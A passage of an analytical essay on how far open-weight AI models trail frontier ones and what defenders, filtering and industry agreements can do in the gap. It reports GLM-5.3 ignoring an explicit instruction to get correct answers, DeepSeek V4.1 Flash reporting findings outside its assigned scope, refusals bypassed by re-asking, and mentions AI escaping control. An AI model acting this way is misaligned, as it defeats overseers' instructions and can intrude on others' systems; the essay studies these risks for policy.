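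PortBench is also private, so developers can't train for it. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test of its own. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate the gap, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosting services that can make them perform worse.

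A lag also measures how long it took to match an older model, which is different from the current gap to the best available model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. Closed developers also don't always release their strongest models, so the lag behind their internal models is probably longer.

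The latest jump in cyber ability may be harder to copy than the one before it. AISI measured some of its largest ever increases in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it cautions that the lags it has measured don't predict whether open models will match them. It later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with CAISI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks.

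A test published in November, however, suggests that the lag can be zero for a narrow job with good supporting software. The Israeli company A Security planted flaws in web applications it had built itself, so no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI (Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*). The test included no Anthropic model, and each model worked inside A Security's own system of four agents. That system may have done some of the work that better models do unaided.

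None of this establishes how far behind open models are in helping someone make a biological weapon. AISI's study covered only cyber tasks. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were right.

### What defenders can do with a few months

OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol lasted 13 days. If open-weight models are four months behind, or about 122 days, the preview used up

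13 / 122 ≈ 11%

of the lead. With a seven-month lag, it used about 6%. Defenders didn't lose the rest of the lead when the preview ended, because OpenAI's classifiers still limited what the public could do with the model. But the selected customers had only those 13 days in which they could use it and most attackers couldn't.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between early August and early November. At the early pace of repairs, open-source maintainers would have needed almost two years to fix the flaws Anthropic had already reported to them.

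The lag for a restricted model may be longer than these averages. Developers can improve a model by training it on a better model's answers, a method known as distillation, and this is much harder without access to the better model. Withholding a model may therefore slow copying as well as misuse.

Faster repair is the most obvious use of the time, but fixes must also reach users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the source code but hadn't yet sent them to users. Maintainers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it. Organisations that run the software can install updates automatically and replace systems that no longer receive them.

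Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the general case for this kind of preparation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes two things a policy can target. One is the frontier, meaning the best models at the time. These need enormous computing clusters, so governments can track who builds them. The other is a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. A fixed level gets cheaper to reach every year, and something that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming computer within a couple of years.

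Keeping a given capability away from terrorists indefinitely would therefore require more and more surveillance and work less and less well. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until the authorities had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, but still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

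She proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use that time to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security against cyberattacks and plan how to recover from them. Governments could also prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She offers these as illustrations and says she isn't an expert in either field.

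Toner supports limited delays because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because work can start before the dangerous model exists. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who develops and has access to AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

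The main difficulty is how quickly defenders can adapt. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI system that escapes human control.

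Her argument seems right about fixed abilities, but four to seven months is enough for some of her measures and far too short for others. A software company can repair its most serious flaws in that time, but a country can't rebuild its hospitals' computer systems or develop a universal flu vaccine. That slower work has to start from a forecast, without waiting for a release.

### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

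Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why AI capabilities spread even as training the best models gets more expensive. Chips do more calculations per dollar over time, and better algorithms need fewer calculations, so the cost of reaching a given performance falls. More organisations can then afford a model of that performance (the access effect), and each organisation gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

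Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in three years, which many more organisations could afford. But a leader that still spent $100 million could by then train a model that would cost $800 million today, so it would remain ahead of the organisations that had reached today's level.

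Leading developers therefore tend to discover new dangerous abilities first. Pilz and colleagues want them to test for such abilities and share what they find, and want governments to prepare for when the abilities become common. This gives the leaders' tests some value even if their restraint doesn't last. But a leader's better model may not make the older ability any less dangerous, for example if a three-year-old model can already help a novice make a weapon.

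Open-weight release speeds this up, because only one organisation has to pay for the training and everyone else can download the result.

### More organisations, more chances of a mistake

Suppose N organisations have a dangerous model, and each has an independent chance p of using it carelessly, with serious results, over some period. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

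If ten organisations each have a 5% chance of a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty organisations, it is 64%. If one of the ten became perfectly careful, the overall chance would fall only to 37%. A single organisation's good conduct matters much more when few others have the model.

Nobody knows the real value of p, and it probably isn't the same for everyone. Open-weight models may need more care from the people who run them, since no provider adds a classifier. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten tasks that involved developing an attack. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again.

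Some of these models also seem worse at staying within limits. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by Irregular, the firm that had built Anthropic's exercises. Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to get the right answer. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assigned task at least 4.5% of the time, compared with less than 2.5% for the others. This would matter little to an attacker, but a company testing its own network might find that the agent had entered another organisation's network.

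*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem that arises even if every organisation means well. Several parties can each take some action alone, such as publishing dangerous research, that affects everyone. Each party acts if it estimates that the action would do more good than harm. All the estimates contain errors, and the action happens if even one party is too optimistic, so it happens more often than it should.

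For example, suppose releasing a model has a true value of −1, each organisation's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and an organisation releases the model if its estimate is above zero. One organisation has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the release is worthwhile. With five organisations deciding separately, the chance that at least one releases the model is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. To bring the risk for ten organisations back down to 16%, each would have to release only if its estimate was above about 1.1.

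Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which a party that could act alone gives weight to what the others think. The parties can share their evidence and reasoning, vote, or leave the decision to an institution. The student replications of GPT-2 were a small example of the unilateralist's curse, because the Munich student's restraint achieved little once the Brown group published. The curse is worse for open weights than for most decisions, because a company can't take back weights it has released, though it can hold back at first and release them later.

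Real organisations aren't independent. They read the same papers, hire each other's staff and buy tests from the same firms, so they tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose that in nine years out of ten, each of ten organisations has a 2% chance of serious careless use, but in the tenth year an industry-wide race raises it to 32%. The average is still 5%. Compared with independent organisations, the chance of at least one failure in a given year falls from 40% to about 26%, but the chance of three or more rises from about 1% to about 7%.

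One company's early release can also raise the average itself, because it gives competitors a reason to cut their own testing short. Sharing information can lower the average, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records.

### Protection that stays in the weights

Published weights include a model's trained refusals but not the developer's account checks or classifiers. Users can easily remove the refusals, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, because the model never learns it.

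Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents that could teach a model about biological threats. To find these, they flagged documents that contained suspicious terms, then used a classifier to judge many of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The resulting models knew much less about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

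They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Filtering has an advantage over refusals because a careless developer who fine-tunes on customer emails would be very unlikely to restore knowledge that the emails don't contain.

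But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had found it. A user can therefore supply in the prompt some of what the developer removed from the weights. To do this, the user needs the right documents or has to give the model tools that can find them, which is much harder for a novice than for an expert.

The results also come from small models and one subject. A larger model might work out missing facts from the ones it has. Filtering suits biology fairly well because much of the danger lies in specific facts that a model could do without. Hacking draws on general programming skill, so filtering out everything useful for attacks would make a model worse at coding. Even in biology, a filtered model is less useful to a vaccine researcher, and the developer has to decide whether to filter before training. Filtering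 future models also doesn't change the ones people have already downloaded.

### Agreements meant to bind rivals

A company that delays a release on its own bears the whole burden for protection that may last only a few months. If its rivals promised to delay too, the burden would be smaller and the protection would last longer.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.

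An outside auditor could help with carelessness inside these companies, for example by checking whether staff run models with the safeguards off. But a signatory that broke its commitments would face only embarrassment. None of the Chinese companies behind GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek signed, so the accord doesn't affect the models whose lag the researchers measured. The government's voluntary vetting framework also leaves out open models, according to The Next Web.

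OpenAI made a more demanding proposal through its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote on 22 November that developers should agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor the models well enough. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, and that monitoring might not improve fast enough to keep up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would apply.

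On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They cited OpenAI's pause in September, and the competitive disadvantage it caused, as a reason for common standards (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

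Pachocki, Altman and Brockman want to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens, it is

exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and doesn't saturate as quickly as an exam, and OpenAI has published its own progress on it even though rivals could learn from the figures (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

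Perplexity has several weaknesses as a limit. Companies would need to test their models on the same text, which none of them had used in training, and correct for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. Fine-tuning can make a model more useful while worsening its perplexity. A model can also become more dangerous at the same perplexity if it gets better tools or more time to reason. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, and a limit would probably have to rely heavily on them.

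The proposal still improves on the accord, because an auditor could check a numerical limit. It would also apply during training, before staff or customers have a finished model to misuse. But so far it is one company's offer, and it sets no limit, date or penalty. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in rules that make its rivals slow down whenever it does.

Congress could make such limits binding on American companies. The Democrats' gains in the midterm elections make this more likely, though Trump has opposed broad restrictions. American law wouldn't stop Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot from training new models in China. They might progress more slowly without new American models to learn from, but if they kept up their pace, they could make up a four-month lag during a six-month halt in the United States.
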